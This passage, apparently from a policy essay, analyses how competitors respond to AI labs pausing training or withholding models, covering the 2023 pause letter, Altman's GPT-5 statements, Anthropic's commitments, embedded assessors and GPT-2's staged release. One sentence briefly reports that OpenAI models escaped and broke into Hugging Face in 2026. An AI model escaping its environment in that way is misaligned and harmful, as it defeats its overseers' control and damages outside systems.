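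The last suspicion is that a company short of chips might move them from training to customers and describe the result as restraint. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, put Altman's talk of slowing down next to OpenAI's decision to stop accepting new subscribers to the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT because Astra was using so much computing power. The two-week RL pause came before Astra's launch, so demand for Astra can't have caused it, but that demand could have made a longer slowdown more convenient.

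These explanations can overlap. Monitoring takes computing power, for instance, so caution makes a shortage worse. For a competitor they differ most in how long they would keep OpenAI from restarting:

| Explanation | The pause should end when | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | new safeguards pass their tests | test results, and the dates of the decisions to stop and restart |
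| Failed run | engineers fix or replace the run | training records from just before the stop |
| Weak finances | the company has better results to show | what it told investors, and when |
| Marketing | attention has moved on | whether training really fell |
| Shortage of chips | new capacity arrives | where the freed chips went |

### Outside assessors as witnesses

Nearly all of that evidence is inside the company, where only employees and invited outsiders can see it. METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can establish when a lab shares its records. But OpenAI decided what to share, and METR thanked it for its willingness to provide broader datasets.

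Both leading labs went further in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have narrower publication rights. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

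An assessor with an employee's access could probably catch an outright fake, since a large training run shows up in schedules, budgets and internal messages. METR's staff at Anthropic seem best placed to do this. At OpenAI, much would depend on the agreed scope, because an assessor studying how a model behaves may have no reason to look at how the company allocates its chips. Confirming that one run has stopped is also easier than confirming that no other has replaced it. To rule out a replacement, the assessor would need a list of all the company's computing, including what it rents, and would have to trust that the list was complete.

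Publication is the weaker part because a lab could reasonably treat everything a competitor wants to know as confidential, namely which runs stopped, how big they were and when they restarted. A report on a two-week pause would also be useless to anyone deciding whether to pause too if it came out a few weeks late.

Assessors seem willing to embarrass the labs that host them, which makes them more credible. The day before OpenAI disclosed its restart, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as 华尔街见闻 noted. The comparison with bank examiners still overstates the assessors' independence, because bank examiners have a regulator behind them, while a lab can presumably stop inviting its assessors. Amodei's proposals for legislation, as Ortutay describes them, would include embedded evaluators as well as mandatory testing by government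 agencies or organisations they license.

Suppose that when training has stopped, an assessor reports a stop 90 per cent of the time, and when it hasn't, the assessor wrongly reports one 5 per cent of the time. A follower that was 67 per cent sure the leader had stopped would be 97 per cent sure after the assessor reported a stop. The follower still wouldn't know the leader's intentions, and no amount of access to current records can settle what a company will do next month.

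Those intentions would matter less if competitors learned promptly of a restart. In the assurance game, slowing while the leader races scored 0, because the follower might stay slow for a long time before finding out. If an assessor reliably reported a restart within days, the follower would lose only those days. If that raised the score to 1.5, the follower would need to be only one-third sure that the leader would stay stopped, instead of two-thirds, and even a fairly distrustful company could justify slowing down.

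## How did competitors and critics respond to the 2023 pause letter?

The question of how competitors would respond to a slowdown first reached a wide public in March 2023. Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

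### A joint stop that bound mainly one company

The signatories proposed a slowdown agreed among labs, with governments stepping in if the labs did not agree. Labs could keep selling and improving their existing models, and would use the six months to write shared safety rules with independent experts.

The threshold did not affect everyone equally, though. OpenAI had the only model at GPT-4's level, so its next larger model would have broken the pause, while followers could have kept training until they matched GPT-4. In the patent models, everyone races hardest when competitors are level.

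The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that six months was not long enough for others to catch up. That holds up fairly well. Google announced Gemini, the first competing model with a serious claim to match GPT-4, in December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4 came out. If OpenAI had paused for six of those months while Google worked at its usual pace, OpenAI would still have been about three months ahead. But it would have lost two thirds of its lead, which is a large sacrifice to request in an open letter. OpenAI's real lead was probably longer, since it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it.

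The staff also believed that the labs' leaders would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all labs would relieve that pressure. This is the reasoning of the assurance game, and the assurance is harder to get as the number of labs grows. Suppose a lab will stop only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all four of its rivals will stop too. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is 0.9⁴, or 65.6 per cent. That is just below two-thirds, so the lab would keep training even though it thought each rival was likely to stop.

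### Who would have carried on

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails instead. A few days later, the Chinese internet regulator proposed that companies submit generative AI for an official security assessment before offering it to the public. Fortune (2023) presented this as an answer to Schmidt, because China was limiting its own developers without waiting for anyone else. But it answers him only in part, since the proposed rule covered services for the public. A Chinese lab could have spent an American pause training a stronger model and submitted it for assessment afterwards.

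Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges" (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). He also questioned who could stop and whether every country would agree to do so. The letter was addressed to all labs, so his first objection misdescribes it, but his second is fair. The signatories could not make a foreign lab comply, and the government moratorium they proposed as a fallback would have applied only within each government's borders. By May, Gates was stressing what "bad guys" could do with the technology (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*). Microsoft had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI that January, so it had much to lose if OpenAI stopped.

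The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who worked at Google, described the coordination problem more generally. In his April letter *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't, which is the worst outcome in the assurance game.

Google was the follower best placed to benefit if OpenAI stalled, yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not take up the idea of a pause. Fortune (2023) reported that he called the letter a "conversation starter" whose spirit was good, and he supported regulation. If a pause had clearly favored followers, Pichai might have shown more enthusiasm. But Google was also planning a model that would go beyond GPT-4, so the pause would soon have limited Google too.

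### The suspicion that signatories wanted time to catch up

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to companies, governments and armed forces. In the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*, he claimed that only people with "no products" wanted a pause. He argued that the race would continue even if the West slowed down, because no country, least of all an adversary, could let the West keep the advantage.

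Some signatories did roughly fit the description. Fortune (2023) noted that they included Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which made image generators, and Connor Leahy, the head of a smaller lab called Conjecture. Three researchers at Google's DeepMind also signed. But many of the best-known signatories were academics with no rival model to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with these two, other AI experts and the heads of several nonprofits, and the staff say that the other signatories had no part in drafting it. A wish to catch up therefore can't explain why the letter was written, though it could explain some of the signatures. A pause would also have helped labs that were behind, whether or not anyone intended it to.

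In a New York Times article in July 2023, which Fortune (2023) summarised, Karp called concerns about the dangers of AI "not unjustified" but maintained that the arms race left no room for a halt. In an April interview he had gone further and said that he would be the first to argue for a pause if the West had no adversaries. If he meant this, he was in an assurance game and thought mutual restraint had almost no chance. But his company sells to armies, so he would have reason to say the same thing even if he were not in an assurance game.

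### Whether there was anything to pause for

Other critics thought human-level AI was too distant to justify a pause. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the letter online in April 2023. LeCun was willing to regulate products but not research and development. He compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI at that stage to designing seat belts for a car that did not exist. Ng thought such AI might take 30 to 50 years, in which case a six-month delay would hardly matter. He preferred to keep building while putting more effort into safety research.

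LeCun, a senior figure at Meta, also predicted that OpenAI's advantage would not last, because others would soon have products with very similar capabilities. He expected the gap to close without a pause, which is slight evidence against the idea that competitors were counting on a pause to catch up. However, Meta gave away the weights of its models, so it had less need than most to overtake OpenAI.

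The two sides also disagreed about precedent. The institute pointed to the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. Ng considered this a poor analogy because a germ could escape from a laboratory, whereas he thought an AI escape, which he took to mean outwitting all of humanity, was implausible for decades. A little over three years later, OpenAI models escaped in a more ordinary sense when they broke into Hugging Face, though they were nowhere near that capable.

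Kurzweil also complained that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. The institute's staff replied that the amount of computing used to train a model was a good proxy for its power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Such a threshold would have worked better in 2023 than in 2026, when labs could make much of their progress through smaller rounds of reinforcement learning.

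### Elon Musk and xAI

The best evidence for Karp's suspicion is Elon Musk's conduct. He was already the director of a new AI company when he signed the letter. The Guardian Nigeria's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported in April that a state business filing dated the company's founding to 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. He had also bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter. He did not announce xAI publicly until 12 July, when he said it would set out to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). If the labs had accepted the pause, it would still have had more than two months to run at that point.

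Musk later sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, and OpenAI used the letter against him. In its counterclaim, OpenAI (2025) alleged that the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, "most notably Musk", caught up. It also alleged that during the months when he kept his own AI company, xAI, secret, he recruited researchers by promising a rival to OpenAI. A counterclaim is written to win a case, but the order of events is not in much doubt, although *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the 2026 trial, contradicts the filing by reporting that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't disclosed xAI, Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter".

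The judge also noticed the inconsistency, calling it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite the risks he cited (Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI that May. The verdict is not evidence of why Musk signed the letter, because OpenAI's defence was that he had known of and supported the plans for a profit-making arm and had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

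The episode is clear evidence that a competitor can call for a pause while building a rival to the company it would stop, but weaker evidence that the pause would have let Musk catch up. xAI's first model, Grok, came out in November 2023 and trailed GPT-4 even on xAI's own tests. A six-month pause would have narrowed the gap, but xAI would still have had no product on the market when it ended. OpenAI's lawyers were writing two years later, when xAI had become a serious rival, which probably made the 2023 threat look larger than it was.

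Outsiders also cannot tell from Musk's conduct whether he was acting from fear or ambition. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported that Musk admitted in June he had never expected anyone to heed the call. Someone who sincerely wants everyone to stop but is sure that nobody will has good reason to build a competitor, and so does someone who simply wants to win. Signing did not constrain Musk in either case, because xAI was far below the threshold and could have fully complied with the pause while working at full speed. A promise to hold xAI back for six months if OpenAI stopped would have been better evidence of his motives.

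### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

Most of these reactions were a few sentences long. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, made a much fuller case against a pause in the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose was writing about a government-enforced moratorium, and assumed that any realistic one would leave out some countries and would not stop the production of better chips.

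Under those conditions, Belrose argued, governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI to get ahead. The researchers who cared least about safety would move to labs in those countries or work for them remotely. As these countries caught up, pressure would grow to end the pause, perhaps abruptly. Belrose was therefore predicting both that competitors would catch up and that they would be less careful about safety.

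Belrose also worried that safety researchers in the paused countries would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could suddenly jump to far larger models when it ended, leaving little time to find and fix new faults.

The size of that jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, released three years earlier, a doubling about every six months. If the computing power available to a lab kept growing at that rate, the first run after a six-month pause could be about twice as large as the run it replaced, and after a five-year pause about a thousand times as large. The objection is therefore serious for an indefinite moratorium but fairly minor for the six-month pause in the letter. Similarly, being limited to GPT-4 would hardly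 have held back safety researchers in 2023, when they had barely begun to study it.

Supporters of a pause usually respond to arguments like Belrose's by saying that they want an international pause, and that it is unfair to judge the idea by a version that excludes China. This answers the objection only if an international agreement is achievable. A campaign for a global pause might produce only a national one, and people who expect that have to decide whether a national pause would be better than none.

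Some supporters defend even a national pause, arguing that followers copy the leader's research and would slow down if it stopped publishing results and releasing models. They add that the other country might feel less need to hurry, or might gain a large enough lead to be careful. Sceptics accept that these outcomes are possible but expect the gap to close anyway. They also argue that the delay would mostly come early, when it is least valuable, and the closer race later, when powerful systems made caution more valuable. The evidence on distillation partly supports the copying argument, but mainly after a follower has caught up, when the leader has already lost most of its room for caution.

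### What the labs did in the six months

No major lab announced that it was joining the pause. Between late March and late September 2023, the leading American developers kept releasing products, and the next generation of models followed on the usual schedule.

| Developer | During the six months | Next major model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | opened GPT-4 to paying developers (July), launched ChatGPT for businesses (August) | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
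| Google | released PaLM 2 (May), trained Gemini | Gemini, December 2023 |
| Anthropic | released Claude 2 (July) | Claude 3, March 2024 |
| Meta | released Llama 2 (July) | Llama 3, April 2024 |
| xAI | announced the company (July) | Grok, November 2023 |

The proposed pause would have allowed the releases of PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2, since all three were weaker than GPT-4 and the signatories had not asked anyone to stop selling finished models. Gemini was the clear exception. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, and outside estimates suggest the largest version took more than twice the computing power used for GPT-4. So the only training run that clearly exceeded the proposed limit during those months was by Google, a follower, although many people had read the letter as an attempt to stop the leader, OpenAI.

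Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" that had kept them from halting. He added that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk had said much the same in June. Since even the organiser and the most famous signatory expected the labs to refuse, a lab had little reason to believe its rivals would stop, and on the assurance reasoning it would have been foolish to stop first.

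Google trained Gemini while OpenAI, the leader, was still competing, so its behaviour does not show whether it would have delayed or hurried the run if OpenAI had stopped. The same is true of everyone in the table. Schmidt, Gates and Karp predicted what competitors would do, and their predictions mattered because they helped to keep the labs moving, but nobody tested them. The closest OpenAI came to a concession was a statement, reported in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI not training GPT-5, CEO says in response to Musk ‘pause’ letter*, that it was not working on its next generation of model.

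## How were labs' statements about not training larger models read?

An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4. Sam Altman denied this on 13 April 2023, three weeks after the date on the letter, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He returned to the subject twice in the next eight weeks, and people interpreted his statements in quite different ways.

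### What Altman said

When Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5, he was correcting the letter, not agreeing with it. In remarks carried by Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*, he called the letter "sort of silly" on this point. He also objected that the signatories had ignored the safety issues raised by other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

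At the same event, Altman said he thought the field was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", according to The Decoder's *Large language models*. AI companies had long advertised their models' parameter counts, the number of adjustable values a model learns in training, and he compared this to chipmakers' old race for clock speed. He expected improvements to come from elsewhere, perhaps from several smaller models working together, though he allowed that parameter counts might still grow.

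On 16 May Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee, where Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI developers should pause for six months. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records his answer that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he rejected a "calendar clock pause", since he didn't know what OpenAI would do after the six months. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass. He expected OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and need to stop, but he saw nothing yet that would keep it from training the next model.

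In June 2023, Sam Altman told a conference in Delhi that OpenAI had a lot of work to do before GPT-5 and was "nowhere close to it" (Lokmat Times' *OpenAI not training GPT-5 for now* (2023)). He said the company was still working on the new ideas it thought it needed.

### Relief, suspicion and indifference

Love (2023), in *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says*, gave the most reassuring interpretation, writing that OpenAI had committed to delaying GPT-5 indefinitely. Altman had said that OpenAI wasn't ready, but he had made no such commitment.

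Others thought Altman was avoiding the question. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* called his reply to the letter "something of a non-answer", because OpenAI would keep upgrading GPT-4 and could make it more capable without giving it a higher number. SiliconANGLE also noted that he had not said OpenAI was pausing work on its other models. On Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers, one reader titled a comment "Marketing" and another wrote "He's being dishonest". The charge is only partly fair, because Altman had openly told the Senate that he saw no reason to hold back.

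Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, considered cost a likely motive for the remark about giant models, because GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train. Cost would also explain why there was no GPT-5 yet. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had historically used around 100 times more computing power for each whole-numbered generation. At GPT-4's prices, a GPT-5 on that scale would have cost about $10 billion, as much as Microsoft had just invested in the company. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would rather people used its products less. OpenAI probably could not have started a GPT-5 of the traditional size that spring even if it had wanted to. By Kydd's standard, the statement therefore gave competitors almost no information about OpenAI's intentions,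 because a lab determined to win would have said the same.

The senators do not seem to have treated the absence of a GPT-5 run as a pause that had already begun. Minutes after Altman's answer, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait". Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter and was testifying beside Altman, agreed that a pause was not realistic.

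Evidence of how competitors reacted is much thinner. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the rival lab Inflection AI, made clear on a podcast that September that he doubted OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and said it would be better if labs were straight about such things. A competitor that does not believe the leader has slowed down has no reason to respond by slowing down itself or trying to catch up. Meyer observed that other companies were entering the field during the week of the MIT event. Amazon unveiled a family of language models called Titan, and reports appeared of Elon Musk's new AI company. Both projects must have been under way well before Altman spoke.

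### Google's merger and Gemini

After the Senate hearing, The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) inferred from OpenAI's schedule that Google should have "its most powerful AI system to date" later that year, in the form of Gemini. Taken literally, this doesn't follow, because Gemini would be Google's strongest system whatever OpenAI did. It makes more sense as a prediction that Gemini would not have to compete with GPT-5 at launch.

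If OpenAI started no run until mid-November, trained for three months and then tested the model for six, GPT-5 could not appear before August 2024. Altman's statement was therefore useful to a follower such as Google, which could reasonably plan to compete with GPT-4 and its upgrades for the next year or so.

Google was moving fast. On 20 April, a week after the MIT event, it announced the merger of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. On 10 May it announced Gemini, which was already in training. Someone who saw only these dates might conclude that Google had heard the leader had stopped advancing and was using the opportunity to catch up.

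Google could hardly have planned the merger of two large research labs, Brain and DeepMind, in a week, and the press had reported in late March that they were working together on a project called Gemini. The success of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had also given Google good reason to hurry. Google announced Gemini six days before Altman told the Senate that there would be no GPT-5 run for six months, so the announcement can't have been a reaction to his testimony. Showing that Altman's words made a difference would require Google's plans from early April and evidence that it then added chips, brought a date forward or cut its testing.

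When Altman testified, he knew that Google was training a model to compete with OpenAI's, and he still expected to wait at least six months before training a successor to GPT-4. Either he was confident in GPT-4's lead or OpenAI could not have started sooner.

### When work on GPT-5 began

In mid-November 2023, almost exactly six months after the Senate hearing, Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5 but gave no release date. OpenAI (2024) first formally announced a new training run on 28 May 2024, writing that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", without naming the model. By OpenAI's account, the run began more than a year after the testimony, so Altman's six-month forecast held.

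OpenAI released a series of stronger models before GPT-5 appeared:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview) |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 |

Later reporting suggests that OpenAI had not stood still. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the company had been working on GPT-5 "from the moment GPT-4 came out". By the time of the report, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for the project, codenamed Orion. Each cost about half a billion dollars in computing, and both fell short of what its researchers had hoped for. This does not make Altman's statements false, because he had spoken about training and the newspaper about work in general, but a competitor would have cared about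 both.

### How a lab can keep its word and keep racing

A follower that slowed down because OpenAI was not training GPT-5 would have overlooked several ways OpenAI could keep advancing, most importantly by making models stronger without making them larger. The reasoning model o1 was built on GPT-4o, and *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* attributes its improvement to extra processing when it answers a question. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With such methods, it could get equal performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

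Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. If OpenAI had promised in early 2025 never to use more computing power in a training run than it had for GPT-4.5, it could still have released GPT-5 that August without breaking the promise. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more computing power, but Altman's 2023 statements did not cover experiments either.

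Altman also spoke only about the near future. "Some time" has no checkable end, and the six months ended in November. A statement that a company has no plans commits it to even less, because it can make a plan the next day without contradicting itself. A listener could also go badly wrong by treating Altman's remark about giant models, which was a view about research, as a forecast of what OpenAI would build. WIRED's *OpenAI’s CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over* took him to mean that the strategy behind ChatGPT was "played out". Less than two years later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* calls its biggest model to date.

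Before training a model, researchers must collect data, test designs on a small scale and wait for chips. This preparation can continue under a promise not to start training, so if it takes a year, a six-month promise does not delay the model. Altman's comments in Delhi about ideas OpenAI was working on describe this kind of preparation.

OpenAI was also developing at least one other language model when Altman spoke at MIT. The Information reported that its engineers began work on a model codenamed Arrakis in late 2022, to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and scrapped the launch by mid-2023 because the model was less efficient than they expected. Fanatical Futurist (2025) instead describes Arrakis as a trial of a proposed new design for Orion, in a training run that started in mid-2023. If that is right, OpenAI was testing a design for GPT-5 at about the time Altman said it was nowhere close.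 His statement could still be true, since a trial run is not GPT-5, but a competitor would have wanted to know about the trial.

Finally, a company can wait until late in a model's development to name it. According to the Journal's report, OpenAI's executives would decide whether Orion was good enough to be called GPT-5, largely on gut feeling. They apparently decided it was not. Willison (2025) reproduced the plan Altman published in February 2025 to sell Orion as GPT-4.5 and make GPT-5 a system that combined several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A promise not to train "GPT-5" would therefore have been almost impossible to break, because the largest run of those years was not given that name. Altman's wording to the Senate, "what will be GPT-5", had the same weakness, although nothing suggests that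 he chose it for that reason.

### Anthropic and the frontier

Two weeks before the pause letter, Anthropic made a statement in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that people later remembered as a promise not to lead the race. The company wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That sentence is about publishing, but the same passage also says that Anthropic first used Claude for safety research and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. A reader could reasonably infer that Anthropic was trying to avoid pushing its competitors.

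Anthropic either told people different things about how far it would hold back, or they understood it differently. In a discussion of its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack so that its research was relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, came away from Amodei with a stronger impression. He reportedly said that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

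When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. A critic commenting on *Anthropic AI made the right call* compared this announcement with Moskovitz's account and accused the company of misleading people about its plans.

Some of Anthropic's defenders denied that it had broken any commitment. They argued that Claude 3 was not far ahead of GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year and had improved since, and that the company's only written commitments concerned safety measures, not its position relative to competitors. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post critical of Anthropic's next release, concedes that staying behind the frontier was "not a hard public commitment", but maintains that Anthropic gave the impression around 2022 that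 it would do so. That seems about right. Several people independently remembered the same assurance, so Anthropic probably gave it in some form, but no published text contains it. The word "meaningfully" would also have made it easy to dispute whether any particular model broke the assurance.

The other defence was that the release would slow the race down. The original post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, argued that if OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices, which would attract investors. Several comparable products would force prices down and split the investment, and the prospect of competition would make the whole field less profitable. This argument conflicts with the patent models, in which firms work hardest when they are level. It also looks weaker now that investors have put enormous sums into several labs at once, though nobody knows how much a single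 dominant lab would have raised.

Even a firm promise from Anthropic never to sell a model stronger than the best on the market would have reassured OpenAI only partly. OpenAI could have slowed down without losing customers to Anthropic, but it could still have lost them to Google. The promise Moskovitz remembered was also about launches, so Anthropic could have kept it while building a stronger model in private. It would therefore not have reassured anyone who feared a rival with self-improving AI.

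In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. Its responsible scaling policy followed in September 2023. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, summed up the pledge as a promise to stop building if the models' capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. That could have produced a real pause, regardless of who was ahead. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* describes how the company later weakened the pledge. By 2026 Anthropic no longer presented itself as holding back from the front. Amodei argued that it had more influence over others when it was ahead, even as he announced a delay to its next training run.

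### Wording a competitor could use

Some later statements from other labs were no more precise. In December 2025 Suleyman, by then in charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, said the company would not continue to develop a system that might run away from it. A competitor could not have told from this which result would make Microsoft stop, or who would decide. OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhat more specific when they paused in 2026. OpenAI identified a particular run it was holding back, and Anthropic gave a minimum length for its delay.

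To rely on a leading lab's statement, a competitor would need to know how much the lab has promised not to do. A limit on computing power makes this clearer than a model's name, because a lab could train the same model under a different name. Altman suggested a computing threshold to the Senate as the easiest way to decide which models should need a licence. He would have preferred to define dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, but thought that would be harder. He also warned that a computing threshold would have to change as methods became more efficient.

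In an example from Epoch AI, a $100 million ceiling on training costs would have stopped a developer from building a $202 million model but not an equally good $22 million one. Epoch AI also found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computing. A ceiling at three times GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all that progress. To constrain a lab in 2026, a ceiling would have to count reinforcement learning and probably experiments, and it would need a rule for small models that learn from a larger model's output. Epoch AI raises this last problem but doesn't settle it, since there is no agreement on whether the larger model's training should count too.

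A competitor also needs to know when the restriction ends. Altman's objection to a fixed date has some force, because reaching the date doesn't show that the models are safe, and a lab can spend the pause preparing to start on the last day. But if the pause lasts until the leader is satisfied, competitors can't tell when it will end. The leader could combine the two approaches by promising to wait until at least a certain date, and after that to give 30 days' public notice before it starts. A follower that had slowed down would then have a month to speed up again.

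Competitors can rely on a lab's statement that it is not training a larger model only if someone outside the lab can confirm it. In February 2023, Morgan Stanley analysts used Nvidia's chip sales to argue that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Two months later, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said it was not. Google and the other followers had no way to tell who was right. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's training schedules could have quickly settled the question. Altman did recommend independent audits to senators, but he wanted them to check whether models met safety standards, which would not have shown competitors how large the next training run was or when it would start.

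## What happened when developers held back finished models?

A competitor can't easily see whether a training run has stopped, but it can see that a model it has read about is not on sale. Delayed releases are therefore a separate test of how competitors respond to restraint. They might copy it by holding back their own models, exploit it by taking the customers, or never notice it. In four well-known cases, a developer kept back an important language model:

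| Model | Developer | Held back | What outsiders knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | its size, design and test results |
| LaMDA | Google | 2021 to early 2023 | that it existed, and later a limited demonstration |
| The first Claude | Anthropic | 2022 to early 2023 | very little |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | from April 2026 | its test results, and some organisations could use it |

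### GPT-2 and the labs that waited too

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. The company published a paper about the model but kept back the larger versions' weights, the training code and the data. It released the other three versions in May, August and November.

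OpenAI also hoped to change how other labs published. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructed the episode from interviews. OpenAI's staff had read a Google blog post in January that mentioned generating "realistic, long articles", and they expected Google to release such a model in the ordinary way. They wanted to shape the discussion before that happened.

Several groups copied OpenAI in holding back models. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news, and at first withheld the largest version. Its lead author did not think it dangerous but worried that publishing it might "rub people the wrong way". Hugging Face decided not to release its large model either, and AI21 Labs released only a version about as big as those already public. Nvidia published the code for a model with 8.3 billion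 parameters but not the model itself. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Fear of embarrassment may therefore explain some of this restraint better than any feeling of safety.

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who later signed the pause letter, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him to explain how people might misuse it, but this persuaded him only a little. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley then argued that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but that labs needed to be in the habit of waiting by the time they built something more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm. His model turned out to be much weaker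 than GPT-2, but he still held it back, writing in *Addendum* that someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

Other developers released similar models without waiting for OpenAI. In August two master's students at Brown University published a model close to the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and argued that OpenAI's delay offered little protection because so many people could do the same. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Grover's creators then published their largest version because similar models were now available.

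When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it said it was following its original plan, but one employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane calls the delay a "partial success" that kept such a model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

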